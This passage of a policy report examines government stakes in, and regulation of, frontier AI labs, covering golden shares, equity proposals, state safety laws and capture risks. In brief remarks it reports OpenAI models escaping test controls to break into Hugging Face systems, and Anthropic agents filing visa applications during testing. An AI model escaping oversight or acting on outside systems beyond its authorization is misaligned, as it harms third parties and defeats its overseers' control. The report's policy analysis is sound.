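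Another term works a little like a veto over the sale of Intel's chip manufacturing business. The government received warrants, which are rights to buy up to 240.5 million more Intel shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's holding in that business falls below 51% within five years. In late October 2026, a Wall Street Journal tally carried by Mint valued the government's stake at about $41 billion, or roughly $95 a share. Intel is free to sell the business, but if the government then used the warrants at that share price, it would gain about $18 billion at the expense of Intel's other shareholders.

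#### The US Steel golden share

The government obtained its golden share in US Steel in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. It is a single share of preferred stock, according to S&P Global. It lets the government stop US Steel from closing or idling plants, moving production or jobs abroad, changing its name or headquarters, or buying American competitors, according to an Associated Press story in the Butler Eagle. The government can also block cuts to the investment that Nippon promised, and appoint an independent director. Trump or someone he designates holds these powers while he is in office, and federal agencies will hold them under later presidents, according to Associated Press' *Trump gets ‘golden share’ power in U.S. Steel buyout* (2025).

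Trump said the share gave him "total control", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump Says US Government Will Get ‘Golden Share’ in US Steel* (2025). He exaggerated, because the vetoes cover only certain decisions, but they soon proved useful. In September 2025, US Steel announced that it would stop processing slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The White House threatened to use the golden share, according to a statement quoted by TTNews, and the company reversed its decision.

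A similar share in a frontier lab could give the government authority over the release of new models, the transfer of weights abroad, or a sale of the company, even though it would own almost none of the lab. Terms like Intel's would give the government much more money but almost no say over these decisions.

### The proposals of 2026

Altman first suggested a government stake to Trump in early 2025, according to a NOTUS report described in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026). In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give citizens a share in the growth AI produces. Sanders announced his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 2 June (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5% of its shares. A person familiar with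 the talks called them very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*.

| Term | OpenAI's plan, as reported | Sanders's bill, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 5% of OpenAI, ideally with similar stakes in other labs | 50% of the largest AI companies |
| How the public gets the shares | The companies give them voluntarily | A one-time tax that companies pay in shares |
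| Income | Payments to households or shares in their investment accounts | Dividends through a public fund |
| Votes and board seats | None reported | Both |
| Power to block decisions | None reported | Yes, if a decision could harm Americans |

Trump told reporters on 5 June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. He said he had spoken to all of the companies and wanted the public to become "a partner" in them. He argued that Americans would like AI better if they benefited from its success. That is an argument for sharing the income, and he did not say whether the government would also want voting rights. Hale's *'It would make 'em rich'* (2026) reported that he was still exploring the idea on 22 June. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic was staying out of OpenAI's plan.

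#### What 5% would buy

A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion, or about $330 for each American household. At the $1.25 trillion valuation of its autumn funding round, the stake would be worth $62.5 billion. OpenAI is losing money, so for some years a public fund would probably have to sell shares to pay households anything.

A government holding 5% of a lab's ordinary shares could not stop the other shareholders from winning a majority vote. At OpenAI, it could not choose the board either, because the nonprofit parent kept the right to appoint the directors when the company restructured in October 2025.

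Anthropic's ordinary shareholders have even less influence than the size of their holdings suggests. The company has five classes of common stock and sells only one to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and all the ordinary shares together carry the other 49.9% (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). A government with 5% of the ordinary shares would therefore have about 2.5% of those votes.

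Sanders's fund would face the same problem, because half of Anthropic's ordinary shares would carry only about 25% of the votes. The fund would need its board seats and blocking powers written into law. Taking half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic would cost their shareholders roughly $1.4 trillion in total at the autumn prices, and they would almost certainly argue in court that the tax was an unconstitutional seizure of their property.

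#### What has happened since

The administration has kept acquiring stakes, but mainly in companies that supply chips, minerals and quantum computers. By late October, it had announced 43 deals worth around $30 billion, including four that month with chip and energy companies. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a count by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, which had estimated roughly 20 in June.

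In late November, Trump said it was "probably not too late" for a stake in Nvidia, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. He also told CNBC that he worried about legal problems, such as accusations of insider trading. By early December, no frontier lab had announced that it was giving or selling shares to the government under any of these plans.

### Why a stake in a lab would probably need Congress

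The Intel deal used money that Congress had already approved. About $5.7 billion came from grants that the Commerce Department had promised Intel under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chipmaking. The other $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, the same law's program to make chips for the military. The administration required Intel to issue shares to receive the money.

The frontier labs have no comparable grants pending. The administration would need tens of billions of dollars to buy 5% of OpenAI, and Congress has not provided money for this purpose. Axios concludes that a deal with the labs would likely require an act of Congress. If the shares were a gift, the government would not need money to buy them. It would still need a law to pay the income from them to households, because the Constitution does not let the executive branch spend Treasury money without congressional approval.

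Still, this administration has often acted first and left the legal questions for later. Tad DeHaven, an analyst at Cato, told CBS News that the administration had built its portfolio without legislation. Intel warned its investors that a court, Congress or a later administration could find its deal unauthorized and void. The government paid nothing for its golden share in US Steel, because Nippon needed federal permission to buy the company. Labs sometimes need permission too, for instance to export a restricted model, and officials could ask for a golden share in return, which would be legally risky but quicker than passing a law.

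Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterms and are likely to investigate the existing stakes in 2027. A law giving Trump new power to buy shares therefore looks unlikely. Democrats might accept a public fund with strict rules, but they would have to agree with Trump on who controlled the voting rights of its shares.

### Anthropic's fund

As an alternative, Anthropic said on 18 October in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved. Those shares would be worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic's November share sale. The fund could give money to nonprofits or pay it directly to particular groups, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. Anthropic promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

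The fund would be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so Anthropic would decide who benefits. OpenAI's plan and the Sanders bill would each make that a public decision. Anthropic's fund would probably have no influence over Anthropic, because Delaware law generally bars a company from voting its own shares through a subsidiary.

The board may add another 2% of Anthropic's shares each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. Anthropic has not disclosed the baseline, and the formula is ambiguous. If the company tripled in value, the fund could reach 13% if each step is half of the baseline, but only 9% if each step is measured from the one before. The board does not have to add any shares (Business Today, *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*).

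Sultan and Shah's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* reports that about 20% of Anthropic's shares would go to public purposes, including earlier commitments. This is four times the stake OpenAI discussed with the government, but the public would have no legal right to direct any of those Anthropic shares. Elon Musk replied that Anthropic should give the shares directly to the public, and promised one SpaceX share to "every kid in America" in 2027. The National values his pledge at about $10.7 billion.

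### Open Global Investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would spread ownership even more widely. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world. He thinks the present system is already fairly close to this and that nationalization would move away from it. The host country, most likely the United States, would still regulate the companies and could block a dangerous model or stop development until a lab met safety standards.

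Bostrom's most detailed example has a company with three classes of shares, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, but the others might be open only to citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI. Foreign governments could invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Bostrom hopes that rivals such as China would race less hard if they owned part of the leading project, though he expects the effect to be small at present.

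He also argues that his model would be fairer than an American state project, which would exclude about 96% of the world's people. He estimates a Gini coefficient (0 is perfect equality, 1 is one person having everything) of 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide stock ownership and 0.96 for a project that benefits all Americans equally and nobody else. This is a reasonable point about money but a weaker one about influence, because an American with no savings could vote for the officials who ran a national project but would have no vote in a company.

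#### Protection from expropriation

Foreign investors would need some assurance that the US government would not take the company once it became valuable. Bostrom suggests public pledges, treaties, and overseas holding companies for some of the intellectual property. The company could also keep data centers and model weights abroad, so that the US government could not seize everything. In a more radical version, several countries would hold cryptographic keys, and American data centers would keep running only while enough of those countries sent regular signals. If the US government broke its promises, a large group of these countries could shut the data centers down, but no country could do so alone.

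His main protection is political. If powerful people in America and elsewhere own shares, they have a personal reason to oppose a seizure. Their opposition may well prevent outright confiscation, but the Fable 5 dispute suggests it would not stop milder intervention. Amazon took the jailbreak to the White House even though it was a major investor in Anthropic. A large investor may have interests that matter more to it than the value of its shares.

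The physical protections, such as Bostrom's plan to store weights abroad, conflict with the security concerns that led Aschenbrenner to want a government project. A government that would not let foreigners use Fable 5 is unlikely to let Anthropic store the model's weights overseas, or to give other countries a way to switch off American data centers.

Bostrom concedes several other weaknesses. AGI companies might be more tempting targets than defense contractors, because they could make huge profits while employing few people. Poor countries would have little influence per person. AI might also advance too fast for ordinary regulation. The government would then need to work very closely with the company, perhaps through a formal partnership, and shareholders would need even stronger protection. Bostrom would still let the government block releases, so even a perfect guarantee against seizure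 would protect only ownership and profits.

By the end of 2026, the market had brought ownership partly in line with Bostrom's model. Anthropic's public offering let ordinary investors buy shares, and an Abu Dhabi investment firm had taken part in an earlier funding round. But Bostrom wanted votes as well as profits to be widely distributed, and Anthropic's founders kept most of the votes.

### A regulator with money at stake

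The most common objection to state shareholding is that officials would profit from a company they are supposed to regulate. When news of the OpenAI stake emerged, the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely. If a delayed release cut the company's value by 10% from the autumn valuation, a government with a 5% stake would lose about $6 billion on paper. That is little compared with the federal budget, but it could matter a great deal to a president who had promised households a share of the gains.

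One reply is that the government already profits when companies succeed. The federal corporate tax rate is 21%, so once a lab makes taxable profits, the Treasury is entitled to a much larger share of them than a 5% shareholder. A stake mainly gives the government a reason to care about the share price, which moves as soon as officials delay a model, and about how particular companies perform.

That second interest creates a risk of favoritism. DeHaven compares the government to a referee who has bought into some of the teams. The government could approve one lab's models faster, or give that lab more contracts, because taxpayers own part of it. Altman responds that every leading lab should contribute a similar stake. This would reduce favoritism among the large labs but would not help smaller competitors. It would also be hard to apply to Google DeepMind, because a stake in Alphabet would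 mostly be a stake in other businesses.

An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that OpenAI's idea looked like a political move to win favor with the administration. The suspicion is hard to dismiss because OpenAI would be offering more than $40 billion in shares to the government that reviews its releases. It would help considerably if an independent fund held the shares, with no voting rights and no contact with the officials who review models. Altman has proposed an international forum to set AI standards, which could also separate the investor from the regulator if governments gave it real authority.

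David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, worries more about political power than profit. According to Ma, he warned that government ownership could lead to a central state AI that rewrites history, enforces ideological conformity and watches citizens. His warning applies much more to the Sanders bill, which would let the government influence decisions, than to a passive stake. But a government could also demand such things from a lab through contracts or private pressure, so banning government shareholdings would not remove the danger.

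### Whether shareholding leads to nationalization

A passive government stake in a lab would more likely substitute for nationalization than lead to it. Part of the political case for taking over the labs is that a few owners might grow extremely rich while other people lose their jobs. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defense software company Palantir, has told other technology executives that their companies will be nationalized unless they take public anger about this seriously. Payments to households might calm some of that anger, and would give voters a reason to oppose measures that reduced the value of their shares.

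Even a majority stake can be temporary. The government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors during the financial crisis and took about 60% of the company, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025). The government later sold its shares at a loss of roughly $10 billion. But General Motors was a failing carmaker that the government never wanted to run for long. Officials might be much less willing to give up control of a lab close to AGI.

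A passive stake might not stay passive. The Commerce Department can amend the Intel agreement on its own to comply with future federal law, so Congress could change the voting terms later. A stake in a lab on similar terms would also make a fuller takeover somewhat easier, because the government would have fewer shares left to buy. This effect would be small with a 5% stake but much larger under the Sanders bill, which would leave the government one share short of a majority.

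A golden share would probably also replace formal nationalization. If it gave the president a permanent veto over releases, the state would hold one of the six decision rights for good, which meets the stricter test for soft nationalization. The government would then have little reason to spend more than a trillion dollars on the rest of the company.

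## Private labs under arm's-length regulation

In this forecast, the labs stay private through the arrival of AGI, under arm's-length regulation. A government can limit what a lab does through industry-wide laws without buying from the lab or owning part of it, and a lab that thinks its regulator has gone too far can go to court.

### Who predicts this outcome

Far more people recommend arm's-length regulation than predict it, and one of the firmest predictions comes from David Sacks, who opposes it. On a podcast released on 7 November, four days after Democrats won control of Congress, he said they were certain to make a major push for AI legislation. He expected this to produce a federal department that must approve every frontier model, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). He also thought its officials would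 use that power to suppress opinions they disliked. As an opponent, Sacks had reason to describe the department in the worst light. If it does approve models but doesn't censor opinions, the labs will end up as regulated private firms.

The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* also reports that the Democratic victories and public worry about AI have made safety legislation more likely. The Cairo Review's forecast fits this scenario only partly, because the classified work it predicts would make the labs more like defense contractors.

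#### The case against state control

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, recommends private development but does not predict it. It argues that competition shows which ideas work because many firms can try and fail, and it points out that the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI companies a few years ago. Like Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, it expects a state that owns part of the industry to play favorites. Companies would then put more effort into pleasing officials and less into improving their products.

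The institute also worries about free speech. It points to the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licenses because he disliked their coverage of the Iran war. An official with similar influence over a lab could shape the answers its models give millions of people. For problems such as inequality, the institute prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulation to public ownership.

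Its best historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter chose to reform the board, concluded that it protected the airlines so thoroughly that the government should abolish it. But the board never owned an airline, so the example is a warning about regulation, especially regulation that decides who may compete and what they may charge. After the board closed, another agency kept regulating aircraft safety, and the airlines stayed private and became more competitive. Safety rules for AI might likewise do less damage than economic ones, although expensive tests can also keep small companies out.

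#### AI as a normal technology

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered a different reason to expect ordinary regulation. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Better models may arrive quickly, but hospitals, banks and courts have to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and satisfy safety rules before relying on them. On this view, governments would have time to adapt existing regulators, and AGI would not arrive as a sudden event that forced officials to take over.

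Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose confining powerful AI to a few trusted organizations, because that would concentrate power. They would rather strengthen society's defenses against misuse, no matter who has the models. In a follow-up that September, they stressed that "normal" does not mean unimportant or predictable.

Their argument supports the forecast only indirectly, because it is mainly about how fast AI will change the economy. The events of 2026 showed that a government can act sooner than that. A model that finds software flaws can endanger a hospital that has never used AI, and the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 three days after its launch. Slow adoption still weakens the case for taking ownership of the labs, but it did not stop officials from intervening quickly.

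### How a general law binds a lab

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, is a good example of such a law. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The act defines these risks in terms of a single incident in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

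The company must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and must tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It sends the same office summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. If a company breaks these rules, the attorney general can sue, and a court sets the penalty. The act does not require anyone to approve a model before its release.

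New York's RAISE Act is similar, while the European Union's AI Act goes further.

| Law | Models or companies covered | Main duties | Maximum fine | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with fuller duties for companies above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and model reports; report critical incidents | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
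| New York RAISE Act | Large developers, under thresholds close to California's | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, by presumption | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |

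The state fines are tiny for a company of Anthropic's size. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day, so it took in enough to cover California's maximum fine for one violation roughly every eight minutes. A fine of 3% of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion, or between five and six days of third-quarter revenue. California would have to prove about a thousand violations to reach the same amount.

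The European Commission can also require a company to restrict a model in the European market or withdraw it, subject to review by the EU's courts. This power is more effective than the fine. The act covers American labs that offer their models in Europe, so it could bind them even if Congress did nothing.

Disclosure laws are also easy to satisfy on paper. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside the safety policy it already had. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a sign that a lab will write one document for the law and another that it means to follow. He doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. Much therefore depends on how California interprets the law. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect the state's choices to influence AI governance in the rest of the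 country and abroad.

One remedy is to have outsiders check the company's claims. SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, and the bill encouraged it by giving certified developers a defense in some injury lawsuits, whereas SB 53 relies on fines. The idea of outside checks has since spread, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers versions from state legislatures, Congress, the executive branch and the industry.

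### Federal control without a federal law

Washington began to limit model releases before Congress had passed any law on the subject. In spring 2026, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that officials had no specific authority to block a release and no published threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but that would have worsened its already poor relationship with the administration.

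Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, described the result of the June intervention over Fable 5 as licensing without known requirements. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he wrote that even the administration did not seem to know which safety measures would satisfy it. He predicted that officials would therefore refuse every request for a broad release until they had a standard. His prediction was too pessimistic, since the government lifted its restrictions on both Anthropic and OpenAI within weeks.

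But it lifted them through private negotiations. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) calls this "presidential regulation," a term from the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. The June executive order did little to change this, since it set up only reviews that Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* calls "nominally voluntary."

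#### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company.

Trump called the commitments "morally binding", according to MeriTalk (2026), but they are voluntary. Congress has not made them law, so the government cannot fine a company for failing to hire an auditor. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to sue a company for falsely telling the public it was following the accord, but a company could avoid such a suit by openly abandoning the commitment.

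#### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later, Trump created a task force to coordinate federal AI policy and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force answers to the president and his chief of staff. Its recommendations are due within 120 days, by around 1 February 2027.

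Hindustan Times describes a charter that covers cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from overregulation. The task force will also consider whether to make labs report security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards. Clayton has shown some interest in such a requirement. He pointed to a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing, and said that companies are responsible for what their products do.

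Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has cited that agency and the Federal Reserve as models for managing risk. But the task force is far from an arm's-length regulator, which would normally be separate from the industry's most demanding customer, in this case the Pentagon. Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's side of the dispute with Anthropic, is one of the three vice chairs, and Defense Secretary Hegseth is a member. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objects that Congress has not authorized the task force, so it may not last.

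#### Congress and the states

Before the election, the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. Another bipartisan proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would allow the secretary of homeland security to have AI products slowed, suspended or shut down. The senators' bill is closer to arm's-length regulation because it provides for judicial review.

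Any federal law would raise the question of whether it preempts, or overrides, state laws on the same subject. In 2025, Republicans tried to impose a multiyear ban on state AI regulation without putting federal rules in its place, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal those laws, and preemption was still in dispute when the new proposals appeared in November 2026.

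*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's updated FRONTIER Act would set a federal minimum. In the same week, California unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside labs. If California adopted them, it would move from requiring disclosure to controlling what the companies do, and a lab there might face stronger state powers than federal ones.

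### The proposals of 30 November

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that labs must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation. One of Amodei's main concerns is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better successors without human involvement, and those successors do the same.

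Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives a detailed account of the principles. The last column adds the decision right that each would limit.

| Principle | What the law would require | Right limited |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before a company trains, internally uses or releases a new frontier model, and public disclosure of serious incidents | None directly |
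| Testing and auditing | Tests by an agency or a licensed outside body, with power to block release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable | Release authority and research direction |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent evaluators with access close to an employee's | None directly |
| Limits on self-improvement | A wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve the next generation | Research direction |
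| Pacing | Safety and security standards that rise with a model's abilities, with power to stop training or deployment if the company falls short | Release authority and research direction |

Amodei considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he would leave companies liable for harm even if they had complied with that law.

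Anthropic has begun to do some of this voluntarily. It delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that this wait is far shorter than the one Amodei wants Congress to impose. It also reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

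Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the OpenAI memo *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They worry that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, one that does what its developers intend, if it were far beyond human understanding.

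A limit on capability would go further than Amodei's plan because it would rule out some models however safe they were, whereas a lab could meet Amodei's standards by making a more powerful model safer. But the memo also praises competition between companies and acknowledges that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. A lasting limit would have to overcome both pressures, and someone would have to measure capability and stop every lab that exceeded the limit, including labs abroad. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes more conventional requests, such as common transparency rules and stronger public bodies to evaluate models before deployment.

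Some critics find such regulation too weak. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Under a ban, the labs could stay private but could not legally build superintelligence, the project for which investors value them so highly.

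### Whether a power to stop training is arm's-length

Regulators routinely keep unsafe products off the market. Stopping a company from training a model, or from using one it has already trained, interferes much more with its business, but there is a good safety reason to do it. In July, OpenAI's models escaped the controls on an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A law that applied only to releases would not have covered that test.

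Drug regulation is a useful precedent because it lets a government stop research without taking general control of it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can halt a clinical trial long before a drug goes on sale, but it must explain its reasons in writing. Drug companies remain private and choose which medicines to develop.

A power to stop training could likewise meet the definition of arm's-length regulation, but only if the standard were public and the same for every lab, and a court could reverse the decision. Amodei's plan partly meets these conditions. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an otherwise hostile commentary, says the plan would let officials block training only through a defined administrative process.

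His waiting period is more doubtful because the agency could extend it. If the law set no limit on extensions, officials could keep a lab from using its best model in research indefinitely. The state would then hold part of the right to direct research, and the law would start to look like soft nationalization.

Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, says in Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* that the capability measures needed to trigger a block are still in development. If Congress granted the power to block before they existed, officials would have to decide case by case, much as they did with Fable 5.

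### Sacks's objection and the reply

Sacks thinks the labs can slow down without a law. In a September post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to go ahead and do so, since Anthropic and OpenAI together set the pace of the field. He argued that they already have good commercial reasons to be careful, because customers dislike unpredictable models and a serious cyberattack could expose a lab to enormous damages.

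Anthropic's decision to delay training shows that he is partly right. But the company chose a 14-day delay for itself while asking for 60 to 90 days for everyone. This suggests that a lab will give up only a limited part of its lead while competitors remain free to catch up. Amodei says American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He also argues that no one should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, and that liability should supplement regulation because it cannot ensure safety alone. Liability is an especially weak deterrent against disasters too large for any company to pay for.

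Sacks also accuses the labs of wanting to suspend antitrust law so they can form a cartel. A statute would partly address this, because Congress would set the pace, so the labs would not have to agree on one.

His objection to prior approval is stronger. In August, he compared the proposed system to the offices where Americans wait in line for a driver's license, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He said that drug and aircraft regulators take years to approve new products, and that a similar delay would let China win. A fixed deadline, such as the 30-day limit in the June executive order, would help only if the agency could finish a serious evaluation in that time.

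### Bank supervision as a test of the forecast

Amodei suggests that lawmakers look to bank supervision when designing rules for embedded evaluators. Federal examiners work inside the largest American banks year-round, where they read internal records, question managers and can order changes to how a bank operates. Shareholders still own the banks and executives still run them, so intrusive supervision can coexist with private ownership for decades. Whether this kind of supervision would work near AGI depends on speed, secrecy and expertise.

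#### Speed

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, after customers withdrew more than $40 billion in one day. Examiners had noticed many of its weaknesses, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they did not act forcefully enough. Supervisors inside a company do not help much if they take months to turn a warning into an order.

AI could change too quickly for legislatures to keep up. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the law doesn't take effect until January 2027. A workable statute would have to let an agency update technical standards without new legislation each time.

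Courts are also slow. Anthropic won a temporary block on the Pentagon's measures within weeks but waited until late August for a final ruling. A lab that waited that long for permission to train a model could lose its lead even if it won its case.

#### Secrecy

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that the company delayed its training run, because only Anthropic knew the original date. Anthropic alone will also decide when its safety work is good enough to start the run. The delay is still believable, because the company had also mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

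Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised embedded evaluators nearly the same access as employees, but Mowshowitz reports that the labs have not fully provided it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, so they do not depend on its goodwill.

The government also keeps parts of its oversight secret. Bank examiners' reports are confidential, and the tests created by the June executive order are classified. An agency has good reason to hide the exact questions it uses to test whether a model can help build a weapon. But it could publish the level of risk it will not accept and the steps that follow a failed test. If it kept those secret too, a lab could not know the rules, and a court would have little basis for reviewing the agency's decisions.

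#### Expertise

The federal banking agencies employ thousands of examiners, and the banks pay fees that help fund them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is much weaker. Ball wrote that senior officials fired its new head, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of hiring him. Many of its staff were also under orders to stop work for much of the crisis that followed the release of Mythos.

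Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that oversees stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body could probably pay more than a federal agency and hire faster. Sacks dismisses the idea as a federal regulator in disguise. He also says METR is too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to count as independent. Whatever the merits of that charge, few people understand frontier models well, and many of them have worked for the labs or taken money from their backers.

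The intelligence agencies employ many of the government's experts in cyber operations, which is presumably why the June executive order gave the National Security Agency such a large role. If Congress does not fund a capable civilian regulator, these agencies may end up testing the models by default. The labs could then remain private, but the agency judging their models would also be one of their customers, and it would work largely in secret.

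## Labs that capture or rival the state

Arm's-length regulation works only if officials write the rules and the labs obey them. In two forecasts, this arrangement fails for different reasons. In capture, labs steer the officials who formally regulate them, so the state keeps its powers but uses them in the industry's interest. In rivalry, a lab becomes so powerful that the government cannot make it obey a lawful order. Officials who changed their minds could still close a lab under capture, but not under rivalry.

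A lab could capture the state without new technology, and doing so would leave evidence in campaign filings, hiring records and drafts of laws. A lab's ability to rival the state depends mostly on AI systems that nobody has built yet, so the case for that outcome rests on history and theory.

### Channels of capture

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is especially likely where technology changes quickly, companies know far more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Frontier AI fits this description well. In a 2024 study, Kevin Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how the industry might gain too much influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials consider, and nine mentioned how companies manage information. Because the interviews collected experts' concerns, they cannot show that capture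 has happened.

Elections are the most visible channel of influence. A lab or its investors can pay for advertisements that help friendly candidates and hurt critics. The mere threat of this spending can also work, because a legislator who has watched a colleague lose may quietly drop a bill.

Staff also move between the labs and the government. In June 2025, the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including OpenAI's chief product officer at the time. Such appointments can bring the industry's assumptions into government, and officials who hope for a job at a lab may avoid offending it. But few people outside the industry understand frontier models, so a government that refused to hire from the labs would know even less about them. An industry background can also end a government career, as it may have for a head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation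 who held the post only briefly.

Control of technical information may matter more. A lab knows what its newest model can do months before anyone outside does, and it chooses which results to share. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls a related tactic "information capture", in which companies give an agency so much technical material that other groups cannot follow the proceedings. Competitors and investors can correct a lab's account, as Amazon did when it told the White House about the flaw in Fable 5, but they have their own interests.

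Agencies can also become dependent on a lab's models. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for $1 for a year. An agency that rebuilds its work around a model will find it hard to punish the company that makes it. So far this dependence has not protected a lab from a determined government. The Pentagon excluded Claude, though having a competitor ready to take over made that easier.

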